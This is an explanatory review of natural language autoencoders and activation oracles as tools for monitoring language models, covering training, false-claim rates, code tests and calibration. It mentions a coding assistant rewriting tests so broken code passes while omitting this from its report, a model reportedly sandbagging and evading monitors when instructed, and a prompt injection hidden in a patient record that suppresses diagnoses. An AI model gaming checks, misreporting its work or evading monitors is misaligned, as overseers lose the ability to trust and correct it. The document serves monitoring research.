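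The encoder learns to list concepts that help predict the next 16 tokens. Training does not reward it for listing information that matters only much later in the text or never reaches the text. The list can also leave out information that the verbalizer could have used. In one test, the verbalizer had to recognise that a disguised prompt would lead the target model to give dangerous instructions. For one of the three kinds of disguise, giving the verbalizer the whole activation instead of the list more than tripled its success rate, even though it had never trained on whole activations. On questions about users' gender and age, which Huang and colleagues had held out from training, using the list reduced performance only slightly once the encoder had trained on 36 million tokens.

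A reader can check an answer against the concepts behind it. Huang and colleagues gave Llama 50 harmful requests, which it refused, usually citing the user's safety. When they asked the verbalizer whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, the verbalizer mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label mentioning legal contexts and responsibility. The labels came from a separate pipeline much like those used for SAE features, which makes the agreement more informative. However, the same label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may have been active for reasons unrelated to the law.

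### Natural language autoencoders

Training an NLA doesn't require known answers, because it compares the original activation with a reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two copies of the target model.

The activation verbalizer, or AV, is a complete copy of the language model being studied. Its fixed prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation replaces the embedding of one token in that prompt. The AV then writes four or five snippets of text.

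The activation reconstructor (AR) is a copy of the language model cut off at layer l, the layer that the activation came from. Its prompt presents the description as the summary of a text and does not include the activation or the original passage. To reconstruct the activation, a learned affine map multiplies the AR's vector at the last token by a matrix and adds a constant vector.

Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

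L = E‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

Here h is the activation, scaled to length 1, and E is the average over many activations and many sampled descriptions. The size of L is hard to interpret alone, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄. An FVE of 0 means the descriptions are no better than this guess, and an FVE of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect.

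As a toy example, suppose activations have only two entries. The first is 0.6 if the text is about forgery and −0.6 if it isn't. The second is 0.8 if the text mentions a deadline and −0.8 if it doesn't. The four possible activations are equally common. Each has length 1 and their average is (0, 0), so the denominator of the FVE is 1 and the FVE is 1 − L.

If the AV's description covers only whether the text is about forgery, it doesn't indicate whether the second entry is 0.8 or −0.8. The AR's best output for that entry is 0, halfway between them. The squared error is then 0.8² = 0.64 for every activation, and the FVE is 0.36. To raise the FVE, the description has to include information about the deadline.

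Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8), from the sentence about the forged invoice that nobody will check before Friday. The AV writes four descriptions, and the AR tries to reconstruct the activation from each.

| Description | Reconstruction | Squared error | Reward compared with the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A forged document." | (0.6, 0) | 0.64 | −0.46 |
| "A forged invoice and a Friday deadline." | (0.5, 0.7) | 0.02 | +0.16 |
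| "A forged passport and a Tuesday deadline." | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.05 | +0.13 |
| "forg forg due due ;; fr" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 | +0.18 |

The AR learns from this group by ordinary regression. Each training step changes its weights slightly to move its reconstructions closer to (0.6, 0.8). The AV needs reinforcement learning, because its output is a series of chosen words and the error can't pass back through those choices as a gradient. Its reward is the negative of the squared error. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use GRPO, which compares each description's reward with the rewards of the others written for the same activation and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the example, the vague description becomes less likely and the other three become more likely. The gibberish gains the most, and the false description gains almost as much as the true one.

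This is possible because the loss trains the AV only to find words that lead the AR to the right vector, whether or not those words are true or readable. If the AR turns "passport" and "invoice" into nearly the same vector, confusing them barely increases the loss. The loss also gives most weight to whatever changes the activation most, which may not be what a monitor needs to know. If the toy activation had a third entry that changed by only 0.1 when the user was lying, missing that change would add only 0.01 to the squared error.

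### What keeps the text readable

The descriptions are readable mainly because of how training begins. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut passages off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that would most help a language model predict what comes next. They train the AV to produce this summary from the activation at the last token, and the AR to produce the activation from the summary. This warm start usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

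Claude writes the summaries from the text alone, so they are its guesses about what another model might be processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "leads the witness" and introduces biases that they haven't studied carefully. The summaries' style, short paragraphs with topic headings, persists through the rest of training. When the researchers skipped the warm start in early experiments, some runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE was rising.

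During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty also discourages the AV from drifting away from ordinary language. It grows as the AV's probabilities for the next word move away from those of a reference model. In the toy example, it could easily outweigh the gibberish's 0.02 advantage over the true description. The penalty would do little against the forged-passport description, which is as fluent as the true one.

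Reinforcement learning raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the NLAs the researchers evaluated. The FVE rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes several times as many steps as the one before. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours, not counting the warm start. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle on Gemma-2-9B, a model a third of the size, took about 12 processor-hours.

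An AV could learn to hide a code in fluent sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French before passing them to the AR. These changes would have broken a code that depended on exact wording or order, but the FVE fell only slightly. The rate of checkable false claims stayed about the same during training, but the writing got worse. Some of that decline may be avoidable. The researchers had applied a logarithm to the reward, and in informal experiments without it, training was slower but the descriptions were better written at the same FVE.

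### An independent version

Chalnev arrived at almost the same method independently and described it in an interim report, *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. The target model is Qwen3-8B, and the warm start uses about 50,000 examples of text prediction and of Pan and colleagues' questions, with no summaries. Reinforcement learning then runs for 4,000 steps, with four descriptions of up to 128 tokens for each activation and a KL penalty against the original model. The reward is the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the activation, and it reached about 0.8, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction.

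Chalnev described 1,000 activations, reconstructed each from its description and looked for the closest match among the originals. The closest match was the right one 95.7% of the time, so the descriptions were usually specific enough to identify their activations. Yet many of them were wrong about the text. For a word problem where Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles.

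Chalnev blames the training signal. The AR is a version of the target model, so it most easily produces the right activation when given something close to the original text. The AV therefore does best by guessing that text. NLA training creates the same incentive, and NLA descriptions do sometimes quote the context word for word. They can't reproduce all of it, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit descriptions to fewer than 500 tokens and train on activations from longer contexts.

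The description also leaves out much of the information in the activation. Chalnev had GPT-5 do six yes/no classification tasks using the descriptions and compared its accuracy with that of linear probes. The probes were more accurate on all six. At the last token of a text, the sentiment probe was right 88.5% of the time and GPT-5 was right 72.5% of the time. For identifying languages, the probe was right 99.5% of the time and GPT-5 50.7%, which is close to guessing, although retraining on text in several languages raised GPT-5's accuracy to 78.5%. On sums with two-digit answers, a probe could read the first digit of the answer from the activation every time, but the digit appeared in only 52% of the descriptions. The AV was smaller and had much less training than the ones for Claude, so these results are little evidence of how well the method can work.

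### Better training for oracles

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the released oracles for Qwen3 often give vague answers, and invent details when asked to be more specific. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to Pan and colleagues' training questions, many of which ask about details of a complicated prompt that the activations may not contain. Because the oracle has to answer anyway, it learns to guess or to give answers too general to be wrong.

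Their replacement starts from reasoning that the target model wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. It aims for questions that are hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the activations there, for example because the model is already preparing its next step. The correct answer comes from the second part, but Sonnet is still guessing that the activations contain that answer.

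Bauer and colleagues measured this and three other changes on AObench, their own set of tests, with scores adjusted for chance. Changing only the questions raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, the largest single gain. Predicting nearby text in the model's own reasoning instead of in web pages raised it from 0.244 to 0.274. Taking activations from layer 22 instead of layer 18 added about 0.025, and using five neighbouring layers helped more. Doubling the strength of the inserted activation made little difference to the total but raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%. All four changes together raised the total to 0.435.

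The researchers describe the gains in ease of use as substantial but the gains in capability as marginal. They ran most comparisons with three random seeds, and their ranking of the changes was consistent across seeds. But they relied on language models as judges, which they describe as noisy when grading open-ended answers, and much of the new training data is mathematical reasoning.

They also tried reinforcement learning, using a judge to reward answers that seemed specific, relevant and not obviously wrong. Some scores rose and others fell. The main obstacle was that the judge couldn't reliably tell good answers from bad ones, which is a problem for any attempt to add truthfulness to the reward. Oracles trained on narrow tasks could match linear probes on those tasks but never clearly beat them.

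An NLA's AV can also be fine-tuned into an oracle, since it has already learned to turn activations into text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the AV for Claude Opus 4.6 at four stages of its training and fine-tuned each version on Pan and colleagues' questions. All four did better than a plain copy of Opus 4.6 with the same fine-tuning, but more reinforcement learning didn't reliably help. The version from right after the warm start sometimes beat the later ones.

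The researchers also compared these oracles with a simpler alternative, PastLens, in which a model learns to reproduce up to 50 tokens of the text before an activation. Oracles that started from PastLens were often as good and took less compute to train. But on one test, those trained on two or three million examples tried to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question. Rewording a question changed scores for all the oracles by as much as ten percentage points, so small differences between starting points mean little. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that an NLA isn't currently the most practical starting point. Bauer and colleagues expect an NLA to become the better starting point eventually, and suggest that their own questions would suit it better than the older set.

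## Three views of what descriptions are worth to a monitor

None of these training methods directly rewards a verbalizer for correctly describing what the target model is doing, so researchers disagree about how much a monitor should rely on the resulting text. Some see it as a source of information separate from anything the model writes. Others think it mostly repeats the transcript or the verbalizer's own knowledge. A third group thinks descriptions are good for suggesting explanations, which someone must then check by other means.

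### Descriptions as a separate channel

The case for a separate channel is that a model generally has to represent its misbehavior in its activations to carry it out, even if its report looks honest. For example, a coding assistant can rewrite a test so that its broken program passes and leave this out of its report. A verbalizer could still reveal the trick by describing the activations that represent the test and the change. Anthropic describes tools like NLAs as suited to auditing because they can surface "things the model knows but doesn't say".

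Hauke and colleagues make this argument for hospitals. Existing defences against prompt injection mostly filter the input, restrict the surrounding system or train the model further to resist attacks, and in their view all of these "work from the outside". In one attack they study, an instruction hidden in a patient's record and disguised as a house style guide tells the model to write a short, cheerful summary with no diagnoses. A reader who sees only the summary has little reason to object, because the problem is what it leaves out. But the model had to process the instruction to follow it, and its activations may show that.

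A general verbalizer also saves the work of training a probe for each problem. The prompt for Hauke and colleagues' judge has one clause for each kind of attack, so the operator can cover a new kind by adding a clause. New attacks may appear faster than anyone can collect labelled examples to train a probe. The judge reads descriptions and never the input, which helps keep a hidden instruction in the input from taking over the judge as well. This protection may be incomplete, since NLA descriptions sometimes quote the input.

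Adding a clause still requires someone to have thought of the attack. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the stronger claim that NLAs can reveal problems nobody thought to ask about. They find it hard to imagine what question would have led them to discover that Claude was treating English-speaking users as Russian. They also consider unprompted descriptions better evidence than answers. An oracle asked whether the model takes the user for a Russian speaker can guess "yes" from the question, while an NLA gets no such hint.

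Karvonen and colleagues argue for oracles partly because theirs could recover some of the secrets that fine-tuning had put into a model. These secrets never appear in the model's input, so a monitor could not have found them by reading it.

A simpler approach would be to ask the target model, for instance, whether it thought it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the model may lie, and that it can go back over the whole conversation when it answers and combine clues it hadn't combined at the time. They speculate that the verbalizer is less able to draw new conclusions because it receives only one activation. It may also report honestly even when the target model wouldn't, because its training rewards it for covering what the activation contains.

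The weakest step in the argument is assuming that the description will include whatever the model represents. Denamganaï points out that information can reach a later output through attention without passing through the one activation that an NLA reads. Even when the information is in that activation, later layers may use it though the verbalizer never mentions it. Hauke and colleagues add that an attacker might design an injection whose internal trace is too faint for the verbalizer to pick up. They consider attacks built to evade the monitor the strongest test still to be done. Until that test is done, a description that mentions nothing suspicious is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

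### Descriptions as a restatement

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) examines where the content of a correct description comes from. It calls information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal state but not by prompting the model. Suppose the target model has learned which country a woman named Alice comes from, and it processes a sentence that mentions only her name. A verbalizer might name the right country because the target model had retrieved it and the activation contained it. But the verbalizer might also produce the same description by recovering Alice's name from the activation and guessing the country from its own knowledge.

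Guessing is hard to rule out because a verbalizer that started as a copy of the target model will often have learned the same facts. If its description contains a fact that the target model was withholding, that fact may have come from the target model or from the verbalizer itself.

Li and colleagues therefore use a text-only baseline, in which a language model receives the original text and the question but no activations. If this baseline does as well as the verbalizer, the test can't show that the verbalizer read anything beyond the text. The verbalizer may still have used the activations, so the result is more direct evidence against the test than against the tool. Some verbalizer developers accept this criticism. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that a language model with the full input would score highly on all the tasks they use to track an NLA's progress. Bauer and colleagues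 write that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate.

Denamganaï generalizes the criticism, arguing that a monitor that reads activations can outperform a transcript monitor only on claims that the transcript leaves open. Claims can be about the input, such as the topic of the conversation, about what the activation contains, or about the whole process, including what the model plans or intends. Monitoring is mostly concerned with plans and intentions, but without access to the model's hidden knowledge, people can check only claims about the input. The claims that are easiest to verify are therefore the least useful for monitoring. Denamganaï suggests that researchers could get around this by creating the internal state themselves, for example by adding a vector to the activations while leaving the transcript unchanged.

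*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws a contrast with SAEs that helps explain why descriptions can seem more trustworthy than they are. An SAE feature has no name until someone inspects the inputs that activate it. An NLA uses ordinary English from the start, so readers may take its words at face value even though nobody has checked them in a similar way.

A transcript monitor or a probe has practical advantages where it can do the job. Hauke and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes considerably more compute than a one-pass detector, because it needs two passes through the model and a new description for every token of the answer. An operator can also count a probe's errors, whereas an oracle's answers come "without any measure of confidence", as Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) write in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for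 Reliable Interpretation*. They propose having the oracle score each possible answer if the auditor can list them, and otherwise sampling twenty answers to see how often they agree. Sampling takes more compute, and a fixed list of answers keeps the auditor from finding something unexpected.

These critics don't reject the tools outright. Li and colleagues call verbalization "intuitive and potentially promising" and ask for better-controlled tests. Their own experiments tested pre-NLA methods on relatively small models, so they don't establish how a newer verbalizer would perform on a larger model.

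### Descriptions as a source of hypotheses

A false description does less harm if someone checks it before acting on it. An investigator who checks it loses some time, but an operator who relies on it unchecked may block a harmless user or clear a dangerous model. This is the main reason to use descriptions to investigate flagged cases but not to decide them. A reviewer reads descriptions at several tokens, forms a hypothesis about what happened, and tests it by changing the prompt, searching the training data or applying another interpretability method. The investigation of the Russian replies followed this pattern.

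Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe NLAs, when used for auditing, as "a convenient way to generate hypotheses", which researchers then validate with other methods that may take more resources. They read descriptions mainly for their themes and give more weight to a specific claim if it recurs at several tokens. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also treat NLAs as auditing tools. They test whether descriptions can help catch a model that has made something up without saying so, and they modify the method to reduce false claims. Mossing also co-wrote the original NLA paper.

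Many people who use descriptions to generate hypotheses also believe that descriptions are a separate channel. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues combine the two views when they write that NLAs "enable hypothesis generation and can surface safety-relevant cognition that models do not verbalize". Anthropic also qualifies its claim about what NLAs can surface, saying that its researchers try to "corroborate findings with independent methods before fully trusting them". The two views are compatible because a description can contain something the model does not verbalize and still need to be checked before anyone relies on it.

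The distinction between a hypothesis and a measurement isn't always clear in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also use descriptions to estimate how often Claude suspects it is being tested. A grader reads descriptions from many transcripts and marks those that refer to a test. The researchers use the result to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly Claude holds the suspicion.

Hauke and colleagues would use descriptions earlier, to flag cases "for human review before their output reaches patient care". A person would still make the decision, but only about flagged cases. Missed cases matter more here because a reviewer may never see an attack that leaves no sign in the descriptions.

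A sceptic could object that a careful reader of the transcript might have formed the same hypothesis without any descriptions. A fluent but false description could also lead a reviewer to look in the wrong place. Checking the hypothesis limits the damage, but only if the reviewer has the time and tools.

### Why the dispute matters now

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and transcript monitors currently check this reasoning as well as the answers for signs of misbehaviour. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI has said that this helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. Several OpenAI researchers also co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". A model may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, or become able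 to do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and sometimes evade the monitors during sabotage tasks.

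OpenAI's evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to do so. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and its evaluations suggest that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. However, OpenAI also found a decline in its standard monitorability evaluations, according to the system card quoted in the commentary *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. The commentator predicts that within a year the chain of thought will very probably be unable to serve its present purpose, though OpenAI still describes preserving monitorability as a core goal.

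Changes in model design could speed up the decline. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers the reaction to Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before each token is written. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque to people.

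OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques "beyond examining the model's chain of thought", but its overview does not propose written descriptions of activations as one of them. Descriptions will become more valuable as the chain of thought becomes less informative, but only if the verbalizer reads what the model represents. If it mostly recovers nearby text, its descriptions will also become less incriminating when the model stops writing incriminating sentences. Descriptions would still have to offer something that probes don't, because probes also read activations.

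### Five questions that separate the views

All three views depend on whether descriptions are true, but they differ in how much error is acceptable. A judge that uses descriptions to flag cases needs a known error rate, while an investigator can work with many wrong details if the themes are right. To be useful to a monitor, descriptions must also contain information that the transcript does not, because even an accurate summary of the transcript would add nothing to it.

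A single general verbalizer may not work across different models. Hauke and colleagues used a separate, matching verbalizer for each of their two target models. Operators often fine-tune or replace their models, and if every new version needs its own verbalizer, much of the saving over probes disappears. Li and colleagues' criticism also implies that descriptions will fail when the target model has learned something the verbalizer hasn't.

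Even a description with new information may reveal only cases that existing monitors already catch. An operator therefore needs to know whether adding descriptions to other signals catches more misbehaviour without too many extra false alarms. The operator also needs to know whether reviewers who see descriptions find the right explanation for a flagged case more often, or sooner, than reviewers who don't. The table lists the answers that would support each view.

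| Question | Separate channel | Restatement | Source of hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the descriptions true? | Yes, including claims about the model's own processing, with a measurable error rate | Often about the text, but not reliably about the model's processing | True enough in their themes, with errors that other methods can expose |
| Do they say anything the visible text does not? | Yes, especially when the text looks harmless | No, or too rarely to justify the cost | Preferably, though pointing out something a reviewer overlooked is also useful |
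| Do they carry over to other models? | Yes, at least to fine-tuned versions of the same model | No, when the verbalizer and the target model know different things | Not essential if auditors can train a verbalizer for each model they investigate |
| Does adding them to other signals catch more? | Yes, because they make different mistakes | No, once the operator has a good transcript monitor or probe | Either answer is compatible |
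| Do they help a reviewer decide what a flag means? | Yes, if readable text is to be an advantage over a probe's score | No more than another look at the transcript would | Yes, even after counting the time spent on false leads |

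## Are the descriptions true?

Claims about the input, the activation and the model's process need different kinds of evidence. Suppose a verbalizer describes the activation at the word "Friday" in the sentence about the forged invoice. The claim that the text mentions an invoice is about the input, and anyone with the transcript can check it. The claim that this particular activation carries information about the invoice is about the activation, and it could be false even though the text mentions an invoice, because the model may not have passed that detail on to this token. The claim that the model is preparing to suggest how to use the remaining time is about its process, and the transcript isn't enough to check it.

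Most of the available error counts cover descriptions of the input text, because researchers can check those. The counts still matter for monitoring, even though monitoring is mostly concerned with the model's internal process. If a verbalizer often gets the text wrong, a reviewer has little reason to trust its description of a hidden plan.

### False claims about the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary passages, including one about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted the checkable claims from each description and judged how specific each claim was and whether the passage supported it. Haiku was generally reliable but put some claims in the wrong category. The researchers call the rate of false claims substantial.

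The passage supported broad claims about its theme, such as Joseon dynasty records, more often than specific claims that named a person or quoted a sentence. Even the false claims were usually related to the passage. For example, one description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention.

Claims that recurred across neighbouring descriptions were also more likely to be true. The researchers had the verbalizer describe the activations at the last ten tokens of each passage, then counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim from the final one. But the ten descriptions are not independent, because the activations share most of their context and the same verbalizer describes them all. If the verbalizer tends to name the same chronicle whenever a passage mentions Korean court records, it will repeat that name even when it is wrong.

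The NLA's reconstructor is another possible check. If a claim reflects something in the activation, deleting it from the description should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Results for individual passages were so noisy that the reconstructor is at best a weak check on any single claim.

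Another experiment suggests that good reconstruction needs very few plausible claims. Denamganaï reports that Zhang and Turner trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in whether the descriptions used for the warm start were plausible or deliberately implausible. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) was almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68, but a language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. The first NLA's plausible share had fallen from 21% during reinforcement learning, whereas the share for Claude stayed flat. The two studies used different models, judges and definitions, and nobody has validated the plausibility judge, so their percentages aren't comparable. Even so, an operator can't take a high FVE as evidence that the descriptions are true.

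### Tests for a hidden code

False claims would be more worrying if they were part of a code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor, because the words could then carry accurate information that no human reader would recognise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing, shuffling and translating the text, and found little sign of one. These changes lowered FVE slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

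Two other rewrites lowered the FVE substantially. One shortened the description to two or three sentences, and the other made it more coherent by removing contradictory claims. Both removed information, so the drop isn't clear evidence of a code. It does suggest that the reconstructor used some claims that a careful editor would cut. The researchers think much heavier training would probably produce a code eventually, although they haven't seen one in their runs.

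Denamganaï looked for a private code in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 60 conversations. A language model that had taken no part in the NLA's training reworded each description without changing its meaning. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards the one produced from a different conversation's description, a much smaller effect than Denamganaï had predicted. Shuffling all the words moved it 15.2% of the way, which Denamganaï takes as a sign that any private code lies in word order. But shuffling also removes much of a description's ordinary meaning, which could explain the result without a private code.

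About 5% of the rewrites did far more damage than the median, moving the reconstruction more than a quarter of the way, even though a judge model had found their meaning unchanged. Readers can't tell from the wording which rewrites these are.

### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

A description can be specific enough to show which activation it came from and still contain false claims. Chalnev's descriptions could be matched to the right activation 95.7% of the time, but they changed the names and objects in a word problem. Denamganaï uses "identification" for the ability to match descriptions to activations, and "discrimination" for the ability to tell a true description of an activation from a false one. A reviewer needs discrimination, because the monitoring system already records which activation each description came from.

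Denamganaï measured both on the same NLA. The activations came from real chatbot conversations, at a token near the end of each. Because human readers would have been too slow, the NLA's reconstructor (AR) took their place. It turned each candidate description c into a vector, and the score was the cosine similarity between that vector and the real activation h:

score(c) = cos(AR(c), h)

Denamganaï tested whether descriptions identify their conversations by comparing each conversation's own description with those of eight other conversations. Across the 40 conversations, the correct description scored higher in all 320 comparisons.

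Denamganaï tested discrimination by having a language model rewrite each description so that one claim became false and almost everything else stayed the same. One description contained nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. The rewrite replaced "trademark" with "copyright" and left the other eight claims alone. Some rewrites only swapped near-synonyms, such as "benefits" and "advantages", so a judge model checked whether the meaning had changed. It confirmed a change in 48% of the one-claim rewrites, and Denamganaï used only those, which covered 35 conversations.

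The original description beat these rivals 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes the 50% expected from guessing. Rivals with two or four altered claims were not reliably easier to reject. The AR could still read the edited descriptions, since a rival identified its own activation from among 40 about 95% of the time, as did an original.

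The score may weakly reflect whether a description is true. When Denamganaï swapped single words mechanically, without trying to make a claim false, the original won between 48.0% and 50.9% of the time, depending on the swapping method. Against false rivals, it won 60.2% of the time. The difference suggests that changing the meaning has some effect beyond changing the wording, but the uncertainty around the 60.2% figure is large.

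### Why reconstruction allows this

Because NLA training never compares a true description with a false one, it discourages a false claim only to the extent that the claim makes the reconstruction worse. Denamganaï's measurements show how small that effect can be. The AR's reconstruction was typically about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one word moved the reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees, and almost at a right angle to the existing error. If these angles are treated as distances on a flat surface, Pythagoras' theorem gives the new error:

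√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06

The error grows by about 0.06 degrees, which is also the average increase Denamganaï measured for the one-claim rivals. The description of a different conversation increased it by almost 24 degrees.

Each angle θ between two vectors of length 1 corresponds to a squared error of 2 − 2cos θ, which training is designed to reduce.

| Description given to the AR | Approximate angle from the activation | Squared error |
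|---|---|---|
| The original | 22° | 0.146 |
| The original with one claim made false | 22.06° | 0.146 |
| A different conversation's description | 46° | 0.61 |

The false claim doesn't change the error to three decimal places. Training thus strongly rewards the verbalizer for writing something specific to the conversation, but gives it almost no reward for writing "trademark" instead of "copyright". It can even favour the false description over a true one that is worded differently. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees on average, about thirty times as much as the false claim did.

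Denamganaï proposes adding a term to the training objective that rewards the NLA for distinguishing true descriptions from false ones. This would require descriptions known to be false, which are easy to produce for claims about the conversation but much harder for claims about a plan.

### What the 60.2% figure leaves open

The experiment covers one released checkpoint of one NLA, and all its false claims are about the conversation. Someone who read the conversation could probably reject most of these false claims, although Denamganaï has not tested this. Descriptions might be better or worse at separating true from false claims about the model's process, but these results don't show which.

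The result also depends on treating the verbalizer's original description as true. If the original claim was false, the edit replaces one false claim with another, and there is no reason to expect the AR to favor either. Suppose this happened in half of the comparisons and the AR performed at chance in those. It would then have to be right about 70% of the time in the other half to reach 60.2% overall. The share of false originals is unknown, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' findings suggest that it isn't zero.

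Using the AR as the reader mostly favours the NLA, because the AR was trained with the verbalizer and its score is calculated using the real activation, which a human reviewer can't interpret. But cosine similarity may be a poor way to use the AR's output. In another of Denamganaï's tests, a small classifier trained on that output ranked original descriptions above reworded versions 90.3% of the time, while cosine similarity did so 53.3% of the time. Denamganaï has not yet tested the classifier on the false rivals.

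### Testing claims about a plan

Claims about the model's process can't be checked against the transcript, but researchers can test some of them by changing the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the couplet in which Opus 4.6 seemed to plan the rhyme "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, with cheese instead of carrots, and used the AR to turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference between these activations to the model's own activation at the end of the first line. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" replaced "rabbit" as the most common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time and some of the new lines were odd.

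This supports the claim about the plan, even though the same descriptions included invented quotations from a poetry collection. So a description that is wrong about the text can still be right about what the model is preparing to write.

In another experiment, the user asked for a random odd number while the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random push of the same kind. The edit didn't add a request for odd numbers, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward rather than simply promoting a word. However, the model's behaviour was sensitive to small changes in this prompt, and the experiment did not appear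 to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

Interventions like these test one selected claim at a time. They show that the tested part of a description corresponds to something the model uses, but they don't give an error rate for the other claims about plans and intentions.

### Vague and invented answers from oracles

An activation oracle's answer can be too vague to be wrong. Jakkli and colleagues reported practical trials of the released Qwen3 oracles in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. About half of the free-text answers were too generic to check, according to the summary in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026).

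Denamganaï offers a way to measure this problem. If a description c is true of a share μ(c) of all activations, its informativeness is

I(c) = −log μ(c)

"The model is processing text" is true of every activation, so μ is 1 and the informativeness is 0. With base-2 logarithms, a description true of half of all activations carries one bit of information, and one true of one in a thousand carries about ten. An accuracy score that ignores informativeness rewards an oracle for descriptions that are true but not useful.

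Bauer and colleagues made the oracle's answers less vague with their new training questions and other changes. Its score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, on a scale where 0 is chance, but it still often invented details. More specific answers also give a judge more to mark wrong, so reducing vagueness can make an oracle look less truthful at first.

The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks. The oracle's explanation, which was about memorable brand names, was made up. Some of the rewordings that shifted these oracles' scores simply replaced the open question "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with one asking whether the assistant had acted "out of ethical concern".

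Some apparent failures come from how researchers score the answers. In Jakkli and colleagues' trials, oracles were close to chance at detecting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle answered "No" to almost everything on a similar task and was 50% accurate. But the gap between the scores it gave "Yes" and "No" ranked the cases well (AUROC 0.83), so the activations and the oracle contained useful information that was missing from the written answers.

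### When to believe an oracle

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that answers given with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues tested several ways to get such a score from four oracles. Their target models were fine-tuned to hint at one of 20 secret words without naming it. The researchers had chosen the word, so they could check each answer exactly. An oracle could not succeed by reconstructing the text, because the word never appeared in it. They tested each oracle on 6,000 cases, which combined the 20 words with 100 prompts and three wordings of the question.

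Researchers first asked each oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, but the ratings were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The Gemma-2-9B oracle gave 100 in almost every case, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong.

Agreement between repeated answers worked much better. The researchers sampled 20 answers to the same question and used the share that matched the most common answer as the confidence score. In one example, an oracle's stated confidence was 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one, while the agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. The AUROCs in the table measure how well each confidence score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

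| Target model | Correct in free text | AUROC of agreement | AUROC of stated confidence | Correct when choosing from the 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.2% | 0.83 | 0.52 | 64.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 0.72 | 0.50 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22.5% | 0.85 | 0.40 | 53.3% |
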